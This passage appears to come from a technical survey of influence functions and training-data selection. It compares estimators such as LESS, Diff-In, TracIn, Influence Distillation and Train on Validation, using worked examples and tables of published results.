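| MAGIC | Small weight change in a fixed run | Repeatable training run | Exact, through derivatives of the whole run | Three to five times training per query; few saved states | Removing small amounts of data | Needs smooth training; slow for many queries |
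| SOURCE | Average effect of removal over runs | Several checkpoints | Gauss–Newton for each segment | Several curvature fits | Unfinished or multi-stage training | Relies on segment averages; inaccurate in the Qwen2.5 test |
| Datamodels | Average output after training on subsets | Thousands of models or more | None | Extremely long training; fast further queries | Reference results for small models | Training cost |
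| TRAK | Average output after training on subsets | Ideally 10 to 100 models | Similar to Gauss–Newton, compressed | Training and one gradient pass per model | Predicting the removal of groups | Weak with one model |

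## From individual scores to a selected subset

The estimators score one example at a time, but a model trains on a whole subset. Choosing the examples with the best scores assumes that their combined effect is the sum of their individual effects. This is a second approximation, on top of any error in the scores. In the four-number example, the 1 and the 2 have the highest influences on the query 2, but the best pair to train on is the 1 and the 3.

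### How examples substitute for or reinforce each other

Suppose a model's two parameters a and b are both 0, and the query's loss is ½(1 − a)² + ½(1 − b)². Adding example A to the training set raises a by 1, adding its near-duplicate A′ raises a by 0.95, and adding B raises b by 0.9. The first-order influences are 1, 0.95 and 0.9, so A and A′ rank highest. Their scores add up to a predicted fall in loss of 1.95, but adding both raises a to 1.95, well past its best value of 1, and the loss falls by only about 0.05, compared with 0.995 when A and B are added.

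Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive a correction for this:

1. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ). Adding a set S to the n training examples shifts the parameters by about Δ = −(1/n) Σ uᵢ, summed over S.
2. To second order, the query's loss then falls by −∇ℓ(z'; θ)ᵀΔ − ½ΔᵀH'Δ, where H' is the Hessian of the query's loss.
3. Substituting Δ gives a fall of

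Σᵢ I(zᵢ, z') − (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ), where κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = uᵢᵀH'uⱼ.

The first sum is the usual total of individual influences. The interaction κ is positive when two examples shift the parameters in ways that affect the query similarly. For A and A′, the terms for the individual examples total 0.95 and the pair's terms total another 0.95. Subtracting both from the predicted 1.95 gives the correct value of 0.05. For A and B, the pair's terms are zero.

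When we remove examples instead of adding them, the double sum has a plus sign, so removing several similar helpful examples does more harm than we would estimate by adding their scores. In the running example, removing the 1 and the 2 together raises the query's loss by 8.1, twice the total of their leave-one-out influences. The first-order estimate is 2.5, and the interaction term raises it only to 3.3, because the formula still treats the parameter shift as linear.

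*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) had instead corrected the parameter shift, which improved the estimates for linear models. Applying both corrections in the running example gives 5.5. But when Heo and colleagues combined them on their test models, adding the 2019 correction either changed the estimates little or made them much worse. They suggest that in a non-convex model the parameters may not change smoothly with the weights.

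For logistic regression, κ is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. The errors have the same sign if the examples share a class and opposite signs otherwise. Two similar images of a cat are therefore partly redundant, while a cat and a similar-looking dog help more together than separately because they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

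Heo and colleagues tested the estimates by removing groups of examples and retraining models ranging from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. They built the groups from similar examples, for which adding individual scores should fail. The interaction term raised the rank correlation with the real effects in all six settings, by up to 0.67. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* had found that summed scores correlated well with the real effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets, even when the predicted effect sizes were far off. Its theory shows that this correlation need not hold in general.

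### The most influential subset

One way to check whether a conclusion depends on a few observations is to find the k examples whose removal would change a prediction most. The standard method selects the k examples with the highest influence scores. Hu and colleagues proved in 2024 that this method can fail in linear regression, even with exact leave-one-out scores.

The failures come from cross-leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value at one data point depends on the label of another. If it is zero for every pair, the effects add up exactly. Otherwise, examples can amplify each other's effects, as the duplicates did earlier, or cancel them. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 5 and 5 and the query is 2. The mean is 3 and the query's loss is 0.5. Removing either 5 lowers the loss to 0.06, so each looks harmful, but removing both moves the mean to 1 and returns the loss to 0.5. Hu and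 colleagues show that cancellation can also occur when the target is the prediction itself.

An adaptive greedy algorithm removes the top example, refits the model, recomputes the scores and repeats. Here it would remove one 5 and stop, because the other 5 would then help. Hu and colleagues prove that in their cancellation setting the algorithm finds the best pair, as long as that pair includes the first example removed. The algorithm beat the one-pass method at every subset size they tested, with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network.

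Adaptive selection still cannot undo a bad first choice. If a cluster of similar examples has the largest joint effect but an example outside it has the largest individual effect, the algorithm wrongly starts with that example. The same problem occurs when we build up a training set. For the query 2 in the four-number example, greedy selection starts with the 2, which gives a loss of zero on its own, and can then never select the pair 1 and 3.

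### Selection rules and the purpose of selection

There are four common ways to turn scores into a subset:

- **Keep the highest.** Sort the scores and keep the top k.
- **Drop the lowest.** This uses the same ranking but usually removes only a small share, so errors near the top don't matter and most of the data's variety survives.
- **Fill quotas.** Divide the data into strata, such as classes, sources or clusters, and choose a set number from each, either at random or by score.
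- **Select greedily with updates.** Add one example at a time and adjust the remaining scores for what the subset already contains.

Heo and colleagues apply the greedy rule without refitting the model. They start from each candidate's influence and subtract its interactions with the examples already chosen. They compute the vectors uᵢ and H'uᵢ once, so each update needs only dot products.

The purpose of the selection determines which end of the ranking to keep. In the running example, the 10 has a self-influence of 14 and the 3 has 0.39. Someone looking for errors would inspect the 10 first. Someone pruning redundant data would drop the 3 and keep the 10, because no other number can replace it. Someone matching a target would ignore self-influence and use influence on that target, which for the 10 is −2 on the query 2 and +12 on the query 9.

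Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why the purpose also affects how well simple ranking works. Data Shapley scores each example by its Shapley value, which already takes interactions into account, yet training on the highest-scoring examples can be no better than training on a random selection. A single score doesn't identify which validation examples a training example helps, so the top of the ranking may contain many examples that all help the same ones. Data Shapley still does well on noisy datasets because wrongly labelled examples tend to harm predictions whatever else is in the subset.

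Their remedy, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation example. Let sᵥ be the sum of the chosen examples' values for validation example v. NASH greedily maximises the sum of −exp(−λsᵥ) over all v, so further help for a validation example counts for less as its total grows. Suppose training examples A and A′ help only one validation example, with values of 1 and 0.95, and B helps only another, with a value of 0.9. With λ = 1 and A already chosen, A′ adds 0.23 and B adds 0.59, so NASH chooses B. With logistic regression, BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH beat both random selection and choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values at every subset size tested. It still beat both when Tian and colleagues added wrong labels, although Data Shapley improved as the noise increased.

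### When the highest scores do worse than random

Heo and colleagues chose between 500 and 5,000 images from pools of 5,000 in MNIST and FashionMNIST, then trained small networks on them from scratch. Keeping the images with the highest first-order scores gave worse results than random selection. At small sizes, nearly all the chosen images came from a few classes, so the networks had few or no examples of the others to learn from. Subsets chosen with the interaction term were spread about as evenly over the classes as random ones and gave a lower test loss. The paper reports this advantage at every size, but it cannot hold at 5,000, where every method selects the whole pool.

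They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. The two influence-based rules in the table use the same pipeline and differ only in the interaction term. All scores are out of 100 and average five seeds:

| Selection | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
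| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 90.0 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest first-order scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Greedy with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 90.4 | 63.4 | 79.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

Simple ranking fell furthest below random selection on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it scored 27 points lower. Greedy selection beat random selection on every task. The formula estimates the effect of adding a subset to the existing training data, but these experiments trained on the subset alone. The results therefore support the rule more than its derivation.

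### Small subsets and pretraining data

Redundancy should matter more when the subset is smaller, since each near-duplicate then takes up a larger share of it. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, tested this with LESS, a 2024 method that compares the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples from the target task. Their greedy rule adds up the chosen examples' relevance to the target and subtracts a penalty for similar gradients within the subset. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for Llama-2-7B:

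| Share of data kept | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 45.9 | 45.0 |
| Highest LESS scores | 50.2 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Full method | 51.1 | 48.5 | 47.9 |

The full method also adds as many as ten synthetic examples, so the table does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. In a separate test at 0.5% that does isolate it, selecting examples with the greedy rule instead of taking the top scores raised accuracy from 45.9 to 47.4 with the same gradient features.

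Facility location, a rule that favours variety, did worse than simple ranking. It chooses examples so that each target example has a close match in the subset. The target set was so small that about ten choices covered it, and the remaining choices were practically random.

Simple ranking has done better in pretraining. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, trained a small model to predict the joint influence of pairs of texts, then used it to choose web text for a language model with 412 million parameters. The average score on 22 tasks was 0.214 with random selection, 0.227 with individual influences and 0.235 with interactions included. Individual influences provided almost two thirds of the gain. Texts could reinforce each other as well as be redundant. A maths problem that uses the greatest common divisor, for instance,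 was more useful together with a text defining it. The small model recognised redundancy well but often missed strong reinforcement.

### Judging a subset without retraining

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) scores a set of examples by how closely a weighted average of their gradients can match the query's gradient. A score of 0 decibels is no better than guessing a gradient of zero. For sets of ten, the most influential examples according to DataInf scored −22.9, random examples −2.6 and the least influential −0.1.

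We can conclude little about redundancy from these results, because the weights must add up to 1, so the average cannot shrink long gradients. A single example whose gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long would score −19 decibels. The least influential examples may score close to 0 simply because their gradients are short. Across all sets, the score had a correlation of only 0.09 with whether one step of fine-tuning on the set made the model's original answer more likely. Among sets that scored above 0, the correlation was 0.58.

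### The stale-gradient study

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, tried to speed up LESS by reusing gradients from an earlier checkpoint. After 40 more training steps, the old gradients still gave almost the same ranking as fresh ones, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. But the top tenth of the ranking missed 10% to 22% of the examples that fresh gradients would have selected. Recomputing gradients for the top 30% of candidates recovered the exact top tenth in all seven settings and made the gradient calculations about 3.6 times faster.

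Their tests of the resulting subsets show that the selection rule matters more than these savings. Each pool contained 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 general instructions from a dataset called Dolly, and the target was GSM8K. They chose 1,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them. The quota rule took half from each source and divided each half equally among four ranges of prompt length, choosing the highest scores within each. The table shows the share of GSM8K test problems answered correctly:

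| Selection | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.196 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.263 |
| Random | 0.529 | 0.282 | 0.355 | 0.389 |
| Same scores with quotas | 0.661 | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.553 |
| Quotas, 30% of gradients recomputed | 0.616 | 0.477 | 0.438 | 0.510 |

In every pool, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems, mostly with prompts of similar length. Surprisingly, training only on GSM8K problems gave the worst GSM8K results. The evaluation may be part of the reason, since it required an exact match within 256 tokens and, as Su and colleagues note, accuracies were below published results for the original model.

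Accuracy also depends on the choice of quotas. In a smaller test on 200 problems from one pool, it was 0.100 with quotas for length alone, 0.410 with quotas for source alone and 0.655 with both. Raising the share of GSM8K problems from 50% to 70% lowered accuracy to 0.400.

Su and colleagues retrained four fixed selections with three random seeds each to measure how much results vary by chance. The standard deviation across retrainings on the same selection was 4.25 percentage points. The difference between two subsets trained once each therefore has a standard deviation of about 6 points from training noise alone. The 4.3-point gap between the means of the two quota methods could easily be chance.

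In every pool, selecting by quota beat selecting the highest-scoring examples by at least 18.8 points and random selection by at least 13.2, well beyond this noise. The evidence that selecting the highest-scoring examples is worse than random selection is weaker, because nearly all of the average gap comes from the first pool, where it was 33 points. In the other two pools, the highest-scoring examples were 4.5 points behind random selection and 0.1 points ahead of it.

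## How the choice of estimator changes the retrained model

The selection rule alone can change accuracy by tens of points, so a fair test of two estimators uses the same pool, budget, rule and training procedure, and changes only the scores. The experiments below come close to this, but in each one, the team that ran the comparison had also proposed the method that did best overall.

### Filtering web text for translation

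In an early large test, Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence to clean Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web. Many of the pairs are not translations. Some are in other languages, some have the same language on both sides, and some are near copies or short strings of numbers.

They first trained a translation model on the cleaner WMT17 data and used it to score every Paracrawl pair. They then kept the pairs with the lowest self-influence and trained a new model on them. The scores came from either Arnoldi iteration or random projection, with ten directions each. At the reported speed of 2.2 million pairs an hour on a 16-core TPUv2, one scoring pass takes about 45 hours. The table shows BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

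| Selection | Share kept | BLEU after 10,000 steps | BLEU after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| Simple filters from earlier systems | 14% | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Random projection | 10% | 21.3 | 28.6 |
| Arnoldi | 10% | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Random projection | 5% | 18.7 | 27.9 |
| Arnoldi | 5% | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| Random projection | 1% | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Arnoldi | 1% | 17.8 | 19.6 |

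Arnoldi did better at every budget, but at 5% and 10% of the data its lead shrank as training went on. At 10%, it fell from 3.7 points to 2.2. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that the updates from clean pairs may gradually outweigh those from bad ones. If so, a dirtier selection does harm partly by making the model learn more slowly, and comparing estimators early in training exaggerates the difference between them.

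Both methods did much worse with 1% of the data. The final training loss was less than half of what it was with 5%, and Schioppa and colleagues conjecture that the remaining sentences were too simple for the model to learn useful patterns from them. The scoring method makes this likely, because the 1% rated cleanest are the pairs with the lowest self-influence. These pairs have small gradients, which usually means that the WMT17 model already predicts their translations well.

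As with the corrupted translations, part of Arnoldi's lead may come from the noise that random projection adds rather than from curvature. The comparison has no baseline that uses a random 10% of the corpus, and it doesn't report variation between runs.

The model trained on WMT17 alone scored 36.0 on the same test set, well above every model in the table. Arnoldi scores also helped on data that was already clean. The data selected by Microsoft's filtering system, which had won a 2018 competition on this corpus, gave 36.32. Filtering 25% or 50% of that data by Arnoldi score raised this to 37.38 and 37.20, respectively.

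### Choosing a smaller set of images

The Diff-In study by Tan and colleagues has the broadest comparison of estimators on images. They trained a network on the full dataset, scored each image by its influence on the training loss, kept the images with the highest scores and trained a new network on them. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, and averaged each result over five runs.

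The table adds two other results from the same study. One is the LDS on CIFAR-100 with plain gradient descent. The other comes from a separate test in which 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, and shows the percentage of wrong labels among the fifth of the images that each method ranked as most suspicious. GEX estimates influence from several nearby copies of the trained model, while Moderate does not estimate influence at all. The remaining columns show the accuracy of the retrained network:

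| Scores | LDS | Wrong labels found | CIFAR-100, 20% kept | CIFAR-100, 80% kept | Tiny-ImageNet, 20% kept | ImageNet-1K, 20% kept | ImageNet-1K, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 20.0 | 50.2 | 74.1 | 24.0 | 61.6 | 72.9 |
| Moderate | – | – | 51.8 | 74.2 | 25.2 | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| Influence function | 0.009 | 42.2 | 26.4 | 63.5 | 14.3 | 25.6 | 68.1 |
| DataInf | – | 45.2 | 26.9 | 65.5 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 67.0 |
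| EK-FAC | 0.042 | 42.8 | 27.8 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| GEX | – | 80.0 | 44.8 | 69.9 | 20.5 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| TRAK | 0.240 | – | 49.5 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| TracIn | 0.187 | 79.5 | 50.4 | 72.3 | 24.2 | 61.3 | 73.6 |
| DVEmb | 0.214 | 81.3 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 25.1 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| Diff-In | 0.271 | 91.4 | 52.0 | 75.3 | 26.6 | 61.7 | 75.5 |

When networks were retrained on a fifth of CIFAR-100, their accuracy ranged from 26.4% to 52.0% depending on the estimator, and most of this range was below the accuracy from random selection. Diff-In beat random selection in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and budget and tied in the other, but it was only about half a point better than Moderate on average.

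Influence functions, DataInf and EK-FAC did worse than random selection in every combination. Inaccuracy alone cannot explain this, because uninformative scores would do about as well as random selection. A more likely cause is the use of the average training loss as the target. At a minimum of this loss, its gradient is zero, and the influence formula multiplies every example's gradient by that vector, so every score is zero. In the four-number example at θ = 4, the formula gives 1, 2, 3 and 10 each a score of zero.

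In practice, training stops slightly short of the minimum, so the average gradient is not exactly zero. Estimating it from a random batch, as Tan and colleagues do for Diff-In, also adds sampling noise. Either way, the ranking favours examples with large gradients that point in one nearly arbitrary direction, and these may come from only a few classes. TracIn and Diff-In avoid the problem because they include checkpoints from earlier in training, when the average gradient was still large. The poor results for influence functions are therefore weak evidence about how they would perform with a separate validation set as the target.

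According to the study, the scoring networks for this experiment used contaminated data, but the results suggest that the data was clean. The accuracies for a random 80% of each dataset are identical to those in another experiment for retraining without the 20% of examples with wrong labels. Clean data would explain the match, because removing randomly placed errors also leaves a random 80% of the clean data. If there were no wrong labels to remove, a method could improve on random selection only by choosing more useful or more varied images.

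### Whether accurate scores choose better data

We can use the same table to check whether methods that predict retraining well also select images well. Six of the methods have an LDS on CIFAR-100. Ranking them by LDS gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy when 80% of the images are kept. When 20% are kept, the rank correlation between LDS and accuracy is 0.83.

Much of this agreement comes from the influence function and EK-FAC scoring far below the other four methods. Among those four, the rank correlation at 20% is 0.4. TRAK has the second-highest LDS but the lowest accuracy of the four. Tan and colleagues also measured the LDS on validation loss but selected images by training loss, so the two columns concern different targets.

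A subset chosen by an estimator with a positive LDS can still be worse than a random one. EK-FAC's LDS was slightly above zero, but training on its subset gave accuracy 22 points lower than training on a random subset. The LDS tests an estimator's predictions for random subsets, whereas selection takes examples from the extreme end of the ranking, where errors and redundancy are concentrated.

How well an estimator finds wrong labels is an even less reliable guide to how well its subsets train a model. GEX found 80% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100, slightly more than TracIn, but its subsets of clean images were worse than random ones at every budget. On ImageNet-1K, GEX found only 23.1% of the wrong labels, while TracIn and DVEmb each found more than 44%.

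Diff-In's lead over Moderate was also small when other architectures trained on the selected images. With a fifth of the data, SENet reached 55.62% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using Diff-In's selection, 55.57% using Moderate's and 53.57% using a random one. EfficientNet-B0 reached 48.82% with Diff-In, 48.58% with Moderate and 42.42% with random selection. On Tiny-ImageNet, Diff-In led Moderate by 0.37 points with SENet and 0.26 with EfficientNet-B0. The study gives no spread for these results, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

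The results also depend on the pool from which examples are selected. When Tan and colleagues selected from the web image–text pairs of CC12M and tested the models on ImageNet without further training, every influence estimator beat random selection, including the three that had failed on curated images. With 10% of the pairs, accuracy was 19.7% for random selection, 22.3% for influence functions, 22.7% for EK-FAC, 24.7% for TracIn and 25.8% for Diff-In. Web data contains more pairs worth dropping, and it probably also leaves a model further from a minimum, so the final gradient is still informative.

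Ranking by the CLIP model's match score gave 24.1%. With 60% of the pairs, the CLIP ranking gave 34.1% and Diff-In gave 36.2%. Training on all the pairs gave 37.2%, so selection saved computation but did not improve the model. A version of Diff-In that uses only the last checkpoint roughly matched the CLIP score. The study's text lists scoring times of 59 minutes for full Diff-In and 10 minutes for the last-checkpoint version, but its table lists 16.2 and 3.2 hours.

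### Correcting a model without retraining it

Some estimators predict the change in the parameters as well as the change in a loss. Tan and colleagues used these parameter predictions to remove the effect of bad data from a trained model, a task that an earlier method, SSSE, was designed for. They trained a model on data with 20% wrong labels and assumed they knew which labels were wrong. They then estimated how removing each mislabeled example would change the parameters, added up these changes, and applied the total to the model.

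| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-1K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with wrong labels | 70.7 | 39.7 | 61.3 | 81.7 |
| Influence function | 70.4 | 38.2 | 64.3 | 82.5 |
| SSSE | 71.9 | 41.5 | 67.2 | 85.7 |
| Diff-In | 73.6 | 42.9 | 68.3 | 89.9 |
| Retrained without them | 74.1 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 92.3 |

The GSM8K column is for Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on maths problems whose final answers had been changed. There, Diff-In recovered 77% of the accuracy that retraining would have restored, while the influence function recovered 8%. On two of the image datasets, the influence function made the model slightly worse.

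This test is demanding because the shift must have the right size and direction, whereas selection requires only a good ranking. Removing a fifth of the data is also far from the small weight change that the influence formula assumes. Diff-In's success here makes it more likely that its code differs from the printed formula.

### Selecting during training with AdamW

All the experiments so far score the data first and then train on a fixed subset. Deng and colleagues compared this with selection during the training run itself. At every step, their method

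1. draws a random batch of candidates;
2. estimates how much including each candidate now would lower the validation loss K steps later;
3. keeps the best candidates, usually half of the batch;
4. updates the model on those candidates alone.

With K = 0, the score measures only an example's immediate effect, as a single step of TracIn does. If K covers all the remaining steps, the score measures the effect through the end of training. This is impractical during a run, so selection after a full run serves as a substitute.

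The language-model test fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, and used 16 questions from the multilingual dataset TyDi QA as the validation set. Each batch had eight candidates, and K was 2. The results below are perplexities on the TyDi QA test set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Selection | All parameters, 50% kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
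|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, after a full run | 2.152 ± 0.063 | 2.175 ± 0.081 | 1.955 ± 0.027 | 1.910 ± 0.065 |
| AdamW-influence, after a full run | 1.957 ± 0.021 | 1.939 ± 0.017 | 1.868 ± 0.028 | 1.872 ± 0.061 |
| SGD formula, during the run | 2.029 ± 0.034 | 2.055 ± 0.077 | 1.810 ± 0.026 | 1.872 ± 0.016 |
| AdamW-influence, during the run | 1.886 ± 0.045 | 1.933 ± 0.018 | 1.764 ± 0.021 | 1.859 ± 0.012 |

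The last two rows differ only in the formula. Matching it to AdamW instead of SGD lowered perplexity by 0.143 when Deng and colleagues trained all the parameters and kept half of each batch. With LoRA and 80% kept, the difference was only 0.013, within the error bars. A small difference is expected there, because two methods that each drop a fifth of the data will mostly keep the same examples. The SGD formula also did worse in the other three settings they tested (two small networks on MNIST, and Llama 3.2-1B on the Alpaca instructions), so the formula that better predicted an example's effect also selected better training examples.

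Selecting training examples during the run matched or beat selecting them afterwards in all four settings. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that errors accumulate with each linear approximation, and an estimate that looks only a few steps ahead makes fewer approximations. They add that selecting after a full run can still be competitive when the learning rate is low or training is short.

The selection rule may also explain part of the difference. An example that scores higher than 40% of the pool would never pass a single cutoff at the median, but if the top four of each random batch of eight are chosen, it has a 29% chance of being chosen each time it appears. Selection during the run therefore keeps more variety, and it also adapts to what the model has already learned. The experiments had no random-selection baseline, so they don't show how much any of the methods improves on chance.

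The best look-ahead, K, was longer at lower learning rates. Deng and colleagues tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on MNIST, and the best value was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A longer look-ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error, which smaller steps reduce. Each tenfold cut in the learning rate raised the best K by a factor of only 2 or 2.5, though the best value at the lowest rate may be higher than 25, the largest they tried.

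### LESS and fine-tuning for a target task

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. A developer who wants a model to do well at one task may have hundreds of thousands of general examples but only a few from the task itself. LESS, by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, adapts TracIn to this situation.

It first trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool, using LoRA, and saves checkpoints along with Adam's running averages. For each candidate z, it computes the step Γ that Adam would take on that example, and compares it with the gradient of a target example z':

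LESS(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z'; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)), summed over the checkpoints.

The cosine removes a bias towards short answers, which tend to have longer gradients because the loss averages over fewer tokens.

The Adam step can change which examples look helpful. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), a candidate's gradient is (2, −0.1), and Adam divides the two entries by 10 and 0.1. If we ignore momentum, the candidate's step becomes proportional to (0.2, −1). Its cosine with the target falls from 0.67 before the rescaling to −0.55 after it, so the candidate now looks harmful instead of helpful.

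LESS needs a gradient for every candidate, which takes about as much computation as a training pass over the whole pool. Two later methods try to avoid this.

### Influence Distillation

Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, start from the effect of a single training step. Each of the n candidates gets a weight wᵢ. If gᵢ is a candidate's gradient, g' the target's gradient and H' the Hessian of the target loss, one step with learning rate η lowers the target loss by about

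(η/n) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢᵀg' − (η²/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ gᵢᵀH'gⱼ.

The first sum adds gradient dot products. The second, an interaction term like the one Heo and colleagues use to avoid redundant examples, has an extra factor of the learning rate. Nikdan and colleagues found this term negligible at practical learning rates, so they drop it. They then require the weights to be non-negative and add a penalty that spreads them over exactly as many examples as the budget allows. Without the interaction term, the examples with nonzero weight are those with the highest dot products.

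Dropping the interactions is safe for one step but not necessarily for a whole training run. The first sum grows with the distance the parameters move, while the interactions grow with the square of that distance. The fine-tuning runs took about 156 steps, so the interactions could matter far more by the end. The selection procedure partly compensates by ranking the candidates separately for each target example and taking the best from each ranking in turn. This stops one kind of candidate from filling the subset.

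To save computation, the method calculates true gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen "landmark" examples. It represents every other example as a weighted combination of landmarks, using a measurement from the model's first four layers that takes less compute than a gradient. It then estimates the example's gradient by combining the landmarks' gradients with the same weights.

The main experiment chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 in Tulu V2, an earlier instruction collection, for each of six tasks. Nikdan and colleagues trained for two passes with AdamW and repeated everything with three seeds. RDS+ ranks examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to those of the target examples, without any gradients. The table shows the average change in score over six tasks compared with random selection:

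| Model | Middle perplexity | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | No selection, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.65 | +1.85 | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.42 | +1.65 | +0.77 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.90 | +4.28 | +6.52 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.40 | −0.28 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The gains for Llama-2-7B are the most convincing because they range from 1.4 to 2.8 points across all six tasks. The large gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13.1. The average gain on the other five tasks is 0.24 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on all the data was no better than training on a random 10,000 examples, so there was little room for any estimator to improve the results.

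A similarity search without gradients therefore did better than the influence-based method on one model and came within half a point on two others. Even the differences for Llama-2-7B may partly be noise. More landmarks should give better gradients, but a separate run with 8,192 landmarks gained 1.93 points, compared with 2.30 for 4,096.

Nikdan and colleagues calculate that their method needs about a third as much compute as RDS+ to select examples. Their calculation counts one token per example, so only the ratio is meaningful. It also leaves out the short training run on 10,000 random examples that their method needs before scoring. For Llama-2-7B, including one pass over those examples would reduce the advantage from 3.2 times to 2.2 times.

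The paper's cleanest comparison of estimators replaces the approximate gradients with nearly exact ones and keeps the rest of the method. The resulting version is a close stand-in for LESS. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 43.2 to 43.7 and the SQuAD score from 83.2 to 84.5. Most of the differences were within the variation between seeds, and the nearly exact version ran with only one seed. Replacing the first-layer measurement with a general-purpose text embedding gave consistently lower scores. The approximate gradients were often far from the true ones, which suggests that selecting 5% of a large pool does not require accurate scores for individual examples, as long as the errors are not systematic.

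The studies also differ in which layers they use. For Llama-2-7B, Nikdan and colleagues took a billion landmark gradient entries from one type of feed-forward matrix, which they found represented the whole gradient well. Schioppa and colleagues had found that using only some layers made Arnoldi worse for translation but slightly better for a vision transformer, so the best choice seems to depend on the model and the task.

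### Averaging over models instead of checkpoints

Yang and colleagues argue that summing scores over checkpoints can do harm, because an example may help at one stage of training and hurt at another, and the two effects cancel. They instead use the gradient dot product at the final model. To make it more stable, they use dropout to create several versions of that model, each with some units randomly switched off, and average over them. This gives them an ensemble without training more models.

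They report that the averaged score does better than other influence-based methods in tests such as finding wrong labels and choosing data for fine-tuning language models. The cancellation they describe occurs in the four-number run, where the 10 helps early on and harms later. But the image experiments by Tan and colleagues favour checkpoints, since TracIn selected much better subsets than the three estimators that used curvature at the final model. The difference in targets could explain why these findings differ, because a validation set usually still has a clear gradient at the end of training, while the average gradient of the training set has almost vanished.

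### Train on Validation

The gradient dot product is symmetric, and *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) uses this to avoid computing gradients for single examples. To first order, a small step on training example z lowers the loss on target example z' by η∇ℓ(z')ᵀ∇ℓ(z), and a step on z' lowers the loss on z by the same amount. We can therefore train once on the target and measure how the loss changes on every candidate, instead of training on each candidate separately.

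In the four-number example, a step on the query 2 from θ = 4 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 3.8. This lowers the loss on the 1 by 0.58 and raises the loss on the 10 by 1.22. The dot products, multiplied by the learning rate, predict a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 1.2.

The method trains a base model for one pass over a small random subset of the pool. It then trains a copy of that model on the target examples, at a tenth of the learning rate, and measures how much each remaining candidate's loss differs between the two models. It repeats this comparison after every pass of the base model and averages the differences. Scoring therefore takes two loss calculations per candidate for each pass, with no gradients to store.

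Jain and colleagues tested ToV on Llama-3-8B with pools of 36,864 instruction examples and 1,024 target examples. They selected up to 8,192 examples from the pool, trained for the same number of steps with every method, and averaged ten runs with freshly drawn data. Across five set-ups with different mixtures of three instruction datasets, ToV gave a lower test loss than random selection in all five and than LESS in four. LESS did slightly better in the fifth, where the pool contained no data from the target's source.

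Choosing data well sometimes improved the model as much as doubling the number of randomly chosen examples. A second task, recognising people's names in text, used a smaller model and six set-ups. ToV again improved on random selection, but LESS did not. Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rates for random selection, which put their own method at a disadvantage.

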